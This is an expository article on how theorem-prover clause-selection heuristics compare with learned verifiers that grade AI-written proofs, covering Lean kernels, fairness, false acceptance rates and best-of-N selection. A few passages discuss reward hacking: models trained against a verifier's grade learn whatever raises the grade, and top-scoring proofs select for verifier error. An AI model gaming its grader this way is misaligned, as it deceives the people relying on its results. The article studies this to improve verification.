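# What Proof Search Heuristics Teach About Learned Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning

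## How provers score partial proofs and how proofs are checked

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a mathematical statement inside a formal logic. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s. Most use a proof search heuristic, usually a numerical score, to choose which partial result to work on next, and a fixed set of logical rules to determine what counts as proved. AI systems that write mathematics in ordinary prose have no such rules, so a human referee, a second AI model, or a formal checker has to judge whether each argument is right. A formal checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a fixed logic.

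In 2026 that decision became a practical problem. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, the proof assistant (software for writing proofs that a computer can check) used for most AI-written formal proofs. Four days later, in *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, so most of the results depended on someone reading the proof. A sign error has since invalidated three of the papers that had no Lean code, as Kevin Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

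On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the AI model Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could read that in a day, yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day. Understanding the certificate requires knowing how searching for a proof differs from checking one, and the older provers show this difference most plainly.

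### Clauses and the given-clause loop

First-order logic is the logic of "for all" and "there exists" over individual objects. Most first-order provers work with clauses, which are formulas of the form "this or that or that", where each part is a simple statement or the negation of one. A variable in a clause stands for any object.

The strongest provers for this logic, such as E and Vampire, work by contradiction. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) describes how the prover turns the axioms and the negated conjecture into clauses, then tries to show that these clauses cannot all be true together. Its basic move, resolution, cancels a statement in one clause against its negation in another and joins what remains. From "A or C" and "not A or D" it produces "C or D". If nothing remains, the prover has reached the empty clause, an "or" with no options, which cannot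 be true. The axioms therefore rule out the negated conjecture, and the conjecture follows.

The given-clause loop organises these moves. All clauses start in a waiting set, which the literature calls passive. In each round the prover selects one waiting clause (the "given" clause), moves it to the active set, performs every permitted inference between it and the clauses already active, and puts the conclusions into the waiting set. It stops when it derives the empty clause or when nothing is left waiting. Real provers also delete redundant clauses, such as "P(a)" once "P(x)" is available for every x.

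The heuristic chooses which waiting clause to process next. Schulz and Möhrmann, in *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving*, put the size of the waiting set at roughly the square of the number of clauses already processed, so a prover soon has to choose among millions. The two standard scores, age and weight, are crude. When selecting by age, the prover takes the clause that has waited longest, which amounts to a breadth-first search. When selecting by weight, it takes the clause with the fewest symbols, partly because short clauses tend to be general and partly because the target, the empty clause, has no symbols. Provers usually keep a queue for each score and alternate between them, for instance taking four clauses by weight and then one by age.

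### A refutation by hand

Take four clauses:

1. P(a)
2. not P(x) or P(f(x))
3. not P(f(f(a)))
4. not P(x) or P(g(x))

For example, let P mean "is even", let a be 0, let f add two and let g add ten. Clause 1 then means that 0 is even. Clause 2 means that adding two to an even number gives an even number, and clause 4 means the same for adding ten. The conjecture is that 0 + 2 + 2 is even, and clause 3 is its negation.

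Provers restrict which clauses they combine, to keep the number of conclusions down. Here the prover may combine two clauses only if one of them contains no "not", a restriction that loses no refutations. Suppose it takes the four input clauses in order and then chooses perfectly:

| Round | Clause selected | New clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(a) | none |
| 2 | not P(x) or P(f(x)) | P(f(a)) |
| 3 | not P(f(f(a))) | none |
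| 4 | not P(x) or P(g(x)) | P(g(a)) |
| 5 | P(f(a)) | P(f(f(a))), P(g(f(a))) |
| 6 | P(f(f(a))) | the empty clause, and two others |

In round 6, the new fact P(f(f(a))) contradicts clause 3, so the search ends. The proof doesn't use clause 4 or P(g(a)), the fact derived from it.

The choices in rounds 5 and 6 relied on hindsight, however. After round 4, the waiting set holds P(f(a)) and P(g(a)). Both have three symbols, so weight scores them equally, though only P(f(a)) is useful. Age breaks the tie correctly only because the rule for f came before the rule for g in the input. After round 5, weight ranks P(g(a)), which is still waiting, ahead of P(f(f(a))), which has four symbols and would finish the proof.

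The number of unnecessary facts grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the goal has f applied n times, a prover that selects by weight alone processes every fact with fewer than n function symbols before it reaches the goal. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such facts, and only n of them belong to the proof. For n = 10, the prover processes 1,023 facts, and the proof uses 10 of them.

A better score for this problem would weight g more heavily than the other symbols. If g has a weight of 3 and everything else has a weight of 1, P(f(a)) scores 3, P(f(f(a))) scores 4 and P(g(a)) scores 5, and the prover follows the table exactly. E has similar heuristics that give a lower weight to symbols from the conjecture, which here contains f but not g. Bartek and Suda train a neural network to predict a weight for each symbol, a task traditionally done by human experts. Such weights are still guesses,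 and giving g a higher weight would hinder the search on a problem whose proof has to pass through g. Suda observes that a perfect heuristic, one that selected only clauses from the eventual proof, must be intractable to compute, since it would essentially eliminate the search.

### Soundness, completeness and fairness

Three properties describe what a prover guarantees, regardless of how its heuristic affects speed. Soundness means that everything the system accepts as proved follows from the axioms. Completeness means that the system eventually finds a proof whenever one exists. It sets no limit on how long this takes, and the loop may run forever if the conjecture does not follow from the axioms. Fairness means that clause selection never indefinitely postpones a clause that could matter.

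In *Verified Given Clause Procedures*, Blanchette, Qiu and Tourret (2023) connect fairness to completeness with a theorem they checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. If the selection is fair, in the limit the prover has drawn every inference that matters from its clauses. If the inference rules can also derive the empty clause from any contradictory set, the prover is complete.

In the worked example, a heuristic that always selects the fact with the most occurrences of g is unfair. After round 4, the prover selects P(g(a)), then P(g(g(a))), then P(g(g(g(a)))), and so on forever, while P(f(a)) stays in the waiting set. The prover never reaches the contradiction, even though it is only two selections away. The heuristic makes the prover incomplete but doesn't affect its soundness. Every fact it derives is still true, including that 10, 20 and 30 are even. Selecting the oldest waiting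 clause on every fifth pick would restore completeness.

Blanchette and colleagues treat soundness separately from completeness. Their formal model permits steps that add arbitrary formulas, because the completeness theorem does not need soundness. To get soundness, one adds the condition that each new state follows from the one before. That condition constrains the inferences but not the queue.

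### What a kernel checks

A prover that has found a contradiction can print the steps that led to it. The example needs only three. The first substitutes a for x in clause 2 and cancels against clause 1, which leaves P(f(a)). The second substitutes f(a) for x in clause 2 and cancels against P(f(a)), which leaves P(f(f(a))). The third cancels P(f(f(a))) against clause 3, which leaves nothing. A checker goes through the steps in order and confirms that each uses the rule correctly. It doesn't need the scores or the other steps the prover tried. Its verdict would be the same if the three steps had come from a neural network, a lucky guess or a dishonest author.

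Proof assistants build on this separation by leaving the checking to a kernel, on which the soundness of the rest of the system depends. The automation and AI models around the kernel can be elaborate and unreliable, because their output isn't accepted until the kernel has checked it as a complete proof. In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly in the programmer's sense, and a proof is an expression. The kernel checks that the expression has that type.

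This is why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be checked in one day. The Lean and Mathlib volunteers exported the raw proof as data, so that malicious code in the sources could not interfere, and ran several checkers on it: Lean's official kernel, independent programs in different programming languages, and two checkers formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Outsiders could check it too. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, started from the published archive, compiled all 175,187 files, replayed them through Lean's kernel, and had a second, independently written kernel check the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. He ran the job with Claude Code, a tool that uses the same family of models that found the proof. This matters much less than it would if Claude had judged the proof itself, because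 the kernels did the checking and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat it. The practice is spreading. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) records a similar rebuild, with three kernels, of a result that Anthropic released in December.

Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority", because he does not know a result to be true until he has studied the proof himself. He has a point, since few readers will ever rerun the kernel's check. But this authority is unusual because anyone with a large enough computer can test it without trusting the prover's author. They must still trust that the kernel has no bug that the proof exploits, and that the formal statement is the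 theorem people have in mind.

### Learned verifiers

When nobody has written a formal proof, a learned verifier can judge the reasoning in place of a referee. A learned verifier is a trained model that scores or judges reasoning without giving a logical guarantee. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write such a model as a function R(p, τ) of a problem p and a piece of reasoning τ in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. In a common set-up, each training example is labelled 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, and the model outputs a number r between 0 and 1. Training reduces a penalty of −log r when the label is 1 and −log(1 − r) when it is 0. The average penalty is lowest when r equals the fraction of correct examples among the inputs that the model cannot tell apart. A score of 0.97 is therefore an estimate of how often similar reasoning is correct, and it applies to a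 new proof only to the extent that the proof resembles the training data.

The labels determine what the score estimates. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution ends in a correct answer. One way to label a partial solution is to have a language model complete it many times and count how often the final answer is correct. A process reward model instead scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. Researchers use this term loosely. Liu and colleagues apply "process reward model" to any step-by-step scorer and note that a step's label may represent either its expected contribution to the final answer or its local correctness.

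A step's correctness and its value can differ in either direction. In the worked example, P(g(a)) is a correct step that brings the goal no closer, so it deserves full marks for correctness and little for value. Conversely, a student who writes "0 is even, so 4 is even, by the rule about adding ten" has given a wrong reason for a true conclusion, and the step will score well if it is labelled only by its conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of training on final answers, and adds that many theorems have no final answer to compare.

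Other learned verifiers are language models that write a critique and then a grade. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls them generative verifiers because they generate their judgement as text after an analysis. For example, a grading prompt in *V1* (2026) tells the model to act as an expert contest grader and give its reasoning, followed by a whole number from 1 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct). The prompt also tells the model to grade only the final answer, so a 10 does not show that the intermediate steps are correct. Written critiques can also assess a solution step by step. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains process reward models that write out their verification, whereas earlier ones produced only numbers.

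The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* reads a whole proof against a rubric, lists the problems it finds, and gives a grade of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. In training, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is a human expert's grade and s′ is the verifier's. Under this scheme, a verifier could receive full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the errors. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to assess whether the listed errors exist and justify the grade, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by that assessment. The list of problems gives a human reader specific claims to check against the proof, which a grade alone does not, but the grade is still the output of a trained model.

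### Guiding and judging

A system can use a score to guide its search, by choosing what to try next, or to judge which results to accept as correct. A wrong score during search wastes time and may cause the system to miss a proof, but a wrong score during judging can lead it to accept a false theorem.

Clause selection only guides the search. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024), a survey of machine learning for provers, notes that such choices typically affect a prover's efficiency but not its theoretical correctness or completeness. Unfair heuristics like the one above are an exception, because they can make a prover incomplete. Replacing a score with random numbers shows whether it guides the search or decides what is accepted. With random clause scores, a sound prover becomes hopelessly slow but still accepts only what follows from the axioms,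 whereas a system that accepts any essay graded above 0.9 would accept nonsense if the grades were random.

A learned verifier can guide a proof search or judge its result with the same weights and the same score, depending on how its choice is used. Suppose it picks the most promising of a hundred attempted proofs. It has only guided the search if Lean's kernel then checks the chosen proof, but it has acted as the judge if that proof goes straight to a reader as the answer.

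*DeepSeekMath-V2* uses grades both to guide the search and to decide when to accept a proof. For a hard problem, the system starts with 64 candidate proofs and generates 64 critiques of each. It keeps the candidates with the best average grades, rewrites them using the critiques, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. The search stops early if a proof passes all 64 verification attempts, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign of high confidence that it is correct. A single model writes the proofs and the critiques, so the 64 verdicts are much less independent of the proof's author, and of one another, than separately written kernels are. Human experts marked the top proofs afterwards for the published results, but a user without such experts would have only the 64 passes as evidence that a proof is correct.

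During training, the verifier's grade is also the reward from which the proof-writing model learns. If a formal checker tests the finished proofs, a bad reward makes the model worse at writing proofs, but the checker still keeps false theorems from being accepted. Without a formal checker, training can reinforce any kind of error that the verifier regularly misses, and the verifier that decides whether to accept the finished proofs misses it too.

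## What theory says a wrong score costs

Elementary arguments show how much harm a wrong score can do, both in guiding a search and in judging its results. The effect on judging is worrying because even a verifier that is right 95% of the time can accept more wrong proofs than correct ones on hard problems.

### A bad order cannot prove a falsehood

A sound inference rule only produces clauses that are true in every interpretation where its premises are true. So if an interpretation makes all of a prover's starting clauses true, it also makes every clause the prover derives true. The empty clause is true in no interpretation, so deriving it proves that the starting clauses cannot all be true together, whatever order the prover processed the clauses in.

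Schlichtkrull, Blanchette and Traytel (2019), in *A Verified Prover Based on Ordered Resolution*, proved this in Isabelle/HOL for a working but slow prover. Every step, including simplifying or deleting clauses, preserves which interpretations satisfy the clause set. Their soundness theorem puts no condition on selection, but their completeness theorem requires fairness, which rules out heuristics like the one that always chose the fact with the most occurrences of g.

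Fairness also assumes that a waiting clause stays in the waiting set. In practice provers run short of memory and time, and *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) mentions discarding exceptionally heavy clauses to keep the set manageable. Vampire's default strategy, as Suda describes it, also removes clauses early, based on an estimate of how fast the prover processes them and how much time remains.

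Discarding clauses can make a prover miss a proof. In the even-number example, suppose the prover discards every derived clause with more than three symbols. It keeps P(f(a)) and P(g(a)) but discards P(f(f(a))), which would have finished the proof, and soon it has nothing left to select. If a prover has deleted only redundant clauses, an empty waiting set is evidence that the conjecture doesn't follow. Here that conclusion would be false, since 4 is even. When the waiting set empties after any other kind of discard, the prover can safely report only "unknown".

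### Why counting symbols is fair

*Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* (Schulz, 2026) gives two standard ways to make clause selection fair. One is to pick the oldest clause now and then. The other is to prefer clauses with fewer symbols, which is surprising at first because a prover that always prefers short clauses seems likely to never pick a long one.

A prover that always selects the lightest clause can't leave a clause waiting forever, provided that every symbol and variable has a positive weight, the problem has finitely many symbols, and the prover deletes repeated clauses. Let c be the smallest of these weights. A clause of weight w then contains at most w/c symbols and variables. Only finitely many clauses are that short, if clauses that differ only in variable names count as the same, so the prover can select only finitely many clauses before it has to select a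 waiting clause of weight w. If it didn't delete repeats, it could derive the same light clause again and again.

The positive weights matter. If g has a weight of 0 in the even-number example and everything else has a weight of 1, then P(g(a)), P(g(g(a))) and all their successors weigh 2, while P(f(a)) weighs 3 and is never selected. Zero weights are sometimes harmless. Schulz's heuristic can give a weight of 0 to whole variable-free terms that occur in the conjecture, and it stays fair because a conjecture contains only finitely many of them.

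A learned score has no such bound. Suda's version of Vampire keeps its waiting clauses in a single queue ordered by a neural network's output, with no separate queue for age. The network's inputs include a clause's age and symbol count, so it may well learn to give long clauses lower scores. But no theorem limits how many clauses can score above a given one. If each extra g raises the score, the search can keep selecting ever longer clauses, just as it does with a weight of 0.

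The missing guarantee is a gap in the theory, but it seems unlikely to lose many proofs in runs as short as those in Suda's main experiment, which gave the prover about ten seconds per problem. Fairness means only that each clause is eventually selected, and in ten seconds even a fair prover doesn't get to most of its waiting clauses. The default strategy that Suda used for comparison already discards clauses, too.

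### What an age queue guarantees

The gap is also easy to close. Schulz's baseline setting for the prover E takes ten clauses by symbol count and then one by age. Selection stays fair if any other score, however bad, replaces the symbol count. New clauses join behind the r-th oldest waiting clause, so its rank by age never gets worse. Every eleventh pick removes the oldest clause, so the prover selects this one after at most r such picks, or by step 11r. If the score happens to choose some of the older clauses first, its turn comes sooner.

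*Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) pairs a cost function with an age queue to ensure fairness. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) also credits age with ensuring fairness, and adds that combining age with weight gives the best results in practice. However, the age queue only loosely limits how long a clause can wait. By Schulz and Möhrmann's rule of thumb, a prover that has processed 1,000 clauses has about a million waiting, and the newest of them is guaranteed to be selected only by step 11 million.

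Schlichtkrull and colleagues instead get fairness from a single queue by making newer clauses heavier. The weight can be any non-negative whole number that rises strictly with the round in which the prover derived the clause. A clause derived in round i weighs at least i, so everything derived after round w weighs more than w. Only the finitely many clauses derived by round w can go ahead of a waiting clause of weight w. The original paper proof of completeness also required the weight to grow with clause size, but the machine-checked version showed that size is irrelevant. For a learned score, it is therefore enough to round it to a non-negative whole number and add the number of the round in which the prover derived the clause.

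### How many accepted proofs are wrong

For a judge, the equivalent question is how many of the proofs it accepts are wrong. Three numbers settle it. Let p be the share of submitted proofs that are correct, s the probability that the verifier accepts a correct proof, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one, its false acceptance rate. Of all submissions, a share sp is correct and accepted, and a share f(1 − p) is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is therefore

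f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + sp).

Take a verifier with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and give it 10,000 proofs:

| Share correct (p) | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

The verifier is the same in every row. Only the supply of proofs has changed.

Among accepted proofs, the ratio of wrong to correct is (f/s) × (1 − p)/p. In the bottom row, accepting every correct proof would lower the share of accepted proofs that are wrong only from 85% to 83%. Lowering f helps more, but when p is 1%, the verifier can accept no more than about one in 2,100 wrong proofs if that share is to fall to 5%.

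Base rates this low do occur. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a project that used AI and then human experts to screen 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. The project classed 13 as addressed, and the solutions to eight of those were already in the literature. If 13 in 700 were also the share of correct proofs among those submitted, about three quarters of the proofs accepted by the verifier in the table would be wrong. The 13 in 700 figure is only a rough guide, because it counts conjectures instead of proofs, and later models have solved many more open problems. A better proof writer raises p, so a larger share of the proofs the same verifier accepts are correct, until people give the system harder problems.

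### More attempts, same ceiling

AI systems usually make more than one attempt at a proof. If a verifier has a 5% chance of accepting each of 64 wrong proofs, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

The chance of accepting a wrong proof also depends on whether the verifier's errors cluster on particular problems. Suppose it accepts every wrong proof on one problem in twenty and none on the rest. It then has only a 5% chance of accepting at least one wrong proof on a random problem, but it accepts all 64 on the problems where it fails. The average number of wrong proofs accepted per problem is 3.2 whether or not the errors cluster.

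More attempts also make it likelier that one of them is correct, so persistence might still seem to pay off. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how far it does. Suppose a system makes N independent attempts and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. Write A = sp + f(1 − p) for the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. The system submits a correct proof with probability

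(sp/A) × (1 − (1 − A)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but the first doesn't depend on N, so it caps accuracy. With p = 0.01 and the verifier from the table, the cap is 15%. After a thousand attempts, the candidates almost certainly include a correct proof, yet the system still submits a wrong one 85% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives cap accuracy in this way whatever the compute budget. A formal checker with no exploitable bug has f = 0, which raises the cap to 100%, so extra attempts can only help.

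The formula takes f as given, which is optimistic for a system that learns from rejections. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) analyses what training can guarantee. Suppose the verifier comes from a finite class of candidates, one of which is perfect, and training picks a candidate that makes no mistakes on m random labelled examples. If m is at least (ln(number of candidates) + ln(1/δ))/ε, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen verifier's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most ε. With a million candidates and both ε and δ set to 1%, training needs only about 1,800 examples.

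The guarantee holds only for proofs from the same source. When a verifier flags step 7 of a proof, the natural response is to rewrite that step and resubmit until the proof passes. The verifier's feedback thus shifts the proofs away from the distribution the guarantee covers.

Balcan and colleagues therefore also study a stronger goal, a verifier that accepts no faulty proof at all on most problems. One way to reach it is to keep every candidate verifier that accepts all the correct proofs seen in training, and to accept a new proof only if all of these candidates accept it. If one candidate is perfect, this method rejects every faulty proof, because the perfect candidate is always kept. The method can also reject correct proofs, and the bound on the training data needed to keep this rare grows with the number of candidates instead of its logarithm. For a million candidates and a 1% rejection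 rate, the bound is about 69 million examples. A neural network can represent vastly more than a million functions, and nobody can check that one of them is a perfect verifier.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) treats the choice as a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. In the first, the verifier locates the first faulty step too late and so passes bad reasoning. In the second, it flags an error too early. The paper studies how well a verifier can learn under a fixed limit on the first kind.

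### Why the highest score selects for error

Many systems have no acceptance threshold and submit the attempt with the highest score. Write the score as S = R + ε, where R is the true quality of the attempt and ε is the verifier's error. If all the attempts are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error in its favour. If quality varies too, the winner usually has both above-average quality and an error in its favour. Suppose R and ε are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The highest score among 64 attempts is then, on average, about 3.3 standard deviations of R above the mean, and half of that lead is due to error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term from statistics.

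With normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring attempt is better than a typical one, and it improves as the number of attempts grows. This doesn't hold for every error distribution. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers scores of the form R + ε, where the quality R has an upper limit and ε is the error. It finds that whether harder selection can backfire depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

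Suppose, for example, that one proof in 100 is correct and scores 0.90. One in 1,000 is wrong but persuasive and scores 0.99. All the others are wrong and score low.

| Attempts | Chance that the top-scoring proof is correct |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 240 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

More attempts help at first because they are likely to include a correct proof, but eventually hurt because they are also likely to include a persuasive wrong one, which is always selected. This verifier is excellent by ordinary standards, since ten of every eleven proofs that score above 0.85 are correct. A system that picked at random among those proofs would submit a correct one 91% of the time after 5,000 attempts. Picking the highest-scoring proof loses this accuracy because the score is least reliable at the top of its range. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*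 proves that, under common conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stricter or changes direction exactly once. Search guided step by step by a process reward model applies this kind of selection many times within a single solution.

A verifier's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves under this kind of selection. Iyengar shows that performance depends on the share of correct attempts at the very top of the score range, which varies from task to task. In Iyengar's comparison, submitting the answer with the highest pooled score from many weak verifiers gave 86–93% correct on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

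### When repeated votes help

One way to make a noisy verifier more reliable is to run it several times on each proof and take a majority vote. This works very well if the errors are independent across runs. If we run the verifier with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05 nine times and accept a proof only when at least five runs accept it, the false acceptance rate drops from 5% to about one in 30,000. At p = 0.01, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong drops from 85% to 0.3%.

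If the errors aren't independent, the gain can vanish. Suppose that 5% of wrong proofs contain a mistake the model never notices, and that it always catches every other mistake. The false acceptance rate is then 5% with either one vote or nine. Iyengar's model covers the cases in between by giving each proof its own probability of winning a vote. As the number of votes grows, the majority's false acceptance rate approaches the share of wrong proofs that win more than half of their votes. If that share is only 2%, and every correct proof passes, two thirds of the accepted proofs are still wrong at p = 0.01, no matter how many votes the system takes.

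Iyengar measured this with eight language-model judges and answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older model. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Going from one vote to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. Voting makes accepted answers more reliable only if the acceptance rate rises by a smaller factor for wrong answers than for correct ones, and here it rose by a slightly larger one. On GPQA, a majority of nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the system submitted the right answer up to 4.8 percentage points more often.

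Repeated judgements of a whole proof can also be unanimous in rejecting valid work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) collected 16 judgements on each of 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and used them to set a threshold that would reject at most about 5% of valid work. At least two of the valid solutions received 16 rejections out of 16. Even if each vote were an independent coin toss, all 16 would go against a valid solution only once in 65,536 cases. Because of these solutions, the threshold had to be more than 16 rejections, which no solution could receive, so the rule rejected none of 58 invalid solutions. A method that asked the model to validate each alleged error separately, also with 16 votes, rejected 45 of the 58, along with 2 of 50 valid ones.

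*DeepSeekMath-V2* ends a search early when a proof passes 64 checks, but these checks have the same weakness. Because one model does all of them, passing mainly shows that the proof contains no error that model tends to notice.

### Where the comparison with clause scorers fails

Clause scorers have some of these problems too. A prover that always takes the top clause from a waiting set of a million picks the highest of a million noisy scores, so it also selects for error. But an overrated clause wastes only one selection and adds the useless clauses that follow from it, whereas an overrated proof becomes the result when a learned verifier is the final check.

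The candidates also come from different sources. A prover generates clauses with fixed inference rules, and training does not change those rules to produce clauses that score better. Suda does introduce some feedback by training each version of the network on proofs found with the previous one, but a clause is credited only if it appears in a finished proof. A language model trained against a verifier's grade, by contrast, learns to produce whatever raises the grade.

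Wrong answers from stronger models can pass checks more often even without such training. Iyengar checked fixed sets of software tests against more thorough ones and found that the share of wrong programs passing the fixed sets rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Among 19 reward models grading mathematics, 16 passed a larger share of wrong answers from the stronger of two models. That difference disappeared once Iyengar reset each threshold so that both models' correct answers passed equally often. A false acceptance rate measured on one model's proofs may therefore not hold for its successor's.

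The training labels also differ in quality. Suda labels a clause 1 if it appears in the proof the prover found and 0 if it doesn't. A 0 can undervalue a clause that a different proof would have used, but every 1 comes from a valid derivation. The larger collections of formal proofs used for training are usually "correct by construction", as Blaauwbroek and colleagues put it. A verifier for prose proofs learns from grades given by people or other models, and if those graders tend to miss the same errors, the verifier can learn to miss them too.

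The simple repair, an age queue, also does not work for a learned verifier. It works in a prover because selecting a clause for no good reason still derives nothing false, whereas accepting every eleventh proof regardless of its grade would add false theorems. A learned verifier needs a second check that fails on different proofs than it does, or a formal checker that accepts no wrong ones.

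## Experiments with hand-built search heuristics

A bad clause score can keep a sound prover from finding a proof before time runs out, but it cannot make the prover prove a false statement. For decades, developers had plenty of experience with this effect but published few comparisons, so their knowledge was mostly folklore. In 2016, Schulz and Möhrmann tested the folklore systematically in the prover E. They ran 14 clause selection heuristics on 13,774 first-order problems from TPTP, the standard library of test problems for provers, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. Thirteen were simple heuristics that tested particular beliefs. The other was a mix of five scores, produced by an evolutionary search.

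| Heuristic | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest clause first | 4,930 | 35.8% |
| Fewest symbols first | 5,340 | 38.8% |
| Both of these, in separate runs | 6,329 | 45.9% |
| Ten picks by symbol count, then one by age | 7,385 | 53.6% |
| The same, with all input clauses first | 7,467 | 54.2% |
| Evolved mix of five scores | 8,423 | 61.2% |

The evolved heuristic solved 71% more problems than oldest-first selection. Extra time mattered much less. With every heuristic, E found about 80% of its proofs in the first second and the rest in the remaining 299 seconds.

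### Why one mixed run beats two separate runs

The separate runs had twice the computing time of the mixed run, yet they solved 1,056 fewer problems. The mixed run therefore solved at least 1,056 problems that neither pure heuristic did.

A proof often needs both old, long clauses and new, short ones. Suppose a proof needs one long clause, twentieth in line by age, and then a chain of three short clauses, each derived from the one before. A prover that selects by symbol count has to process all the shorter clauses before it reaches the long one, and it may never run out of shorter clauses. A prover that selects by age reaches the long clause at step 20, but each short clause then joins the back of the queue. By Schulz and Möhrmann's rule of thumb, the queue holds about n² clauses after n selections, so a clause derived at step n is selected at about step n². The prover would therefore select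 the first short clause at about step 400, the second at about step 160,000 and the third at about step 26 billion.

The 10-to-1 mix selects the long clause by step 220, on its twentieth pick by age. It then finds each short clause near the front of the symbol-count queue. Two separate runs can't do this, because neither can use the clauses the other has derived.

Symbol count and age are both poor scores, but mixing them works because they fail on different clauses, and a clause needs a good rank in only one queue to be selected. Verifiers that judge proofs can't be combined this way. If two verifiers each accept 5% of wrong proofs, and never the same ones, a system that accepts whatever either one passes will accept 10% of wrong proofs. The system would have to require both to accept a proof, and would then reject more of the correct proofs.

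The evolved heuristic mixes five queues instead of two. *Breeding Theorem Proving Heuristics with Genetic Algorithms* (Schäfer and Schulz, 2015) describes how to produce such a mix. The method starts with random combinations of queues and runs E with each one on 50 to 200 problems, for at most three seconds per problem. It keeps the combinations that solve the most problems, then randomly changes their settings and exchanges parts between them to produce the next generation. One of the best evolved strategies solved 8,814 of 15,758 problems in a later test, against 8,750 for the best hand-made strategy, and each solved hundreds that the other missed. The evolved strategy still made one pick in fifteen by age.

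This procedure optimises the number of proofs E finishes, and a combination of queues can't raise that number by getting E to accept an invalid proof. The worst likely outcome is a heuristic that works better on the training problems than on others.

### Which beliefs held up

Schulz and Möhrmann found that preferring short clauses, measured by symbol count, beat taking the oldest first by only three percentage points, a much smaller gap than was generally believed. The exception was problems that consist entirely of single equations and their negations, where symbol counting solved 63% and age 32%. They also confirmed that it helps to process all the input clauses before any derived ones. This solved 731 more problems with pure symbol counting but only 82 more with the 10-to-1 mix of symbol counting and age, probably because the age queue reaches the input clauses early anyway.

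The experiments gave no support for the belief that a prover should prefer orientable equations, even on the pure equation problems. An equation is orientable if one side is simpler than the other under a fixed ordering, so the prover can use it as a one-way simplification rule.

The exact ratio of clauses picked by weight to clauses picked by age made little difference in the prover E, except on pure equation problems. Developers of the older prover Otter had put the best ratio at 5 to 1. In E the best was 10 to 1, but every ratio from 2 to 1 up to 15 to 1 solved between 7,220 and 7,385 problems. On pure equation problems, E solved 60% at 2 to 1 and 70% at 15 to 1.

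Rawson and Reger (2019), in *Old or Heavy?*, tested 29 ratios of age picks to weight picks in Vampire, using one-second runs on 7,947 problems that at least one ratio could solve. The best ratio, one pick by age to five by weight, solved 92% of them. The most extreme, one to 1,024, solved only 73%, but it solved 23 problems that no other ratio did, compared with two for the best ratio. A heuristic that does poorly on average can thus be the only one that works on a particular problem. Varying the ratio during a search can also improve on the best fixed ratio for a problem. On one example, the best of 10,000 randomly varying sequences of ratios cut the number of clauses processed from 330 to 287.

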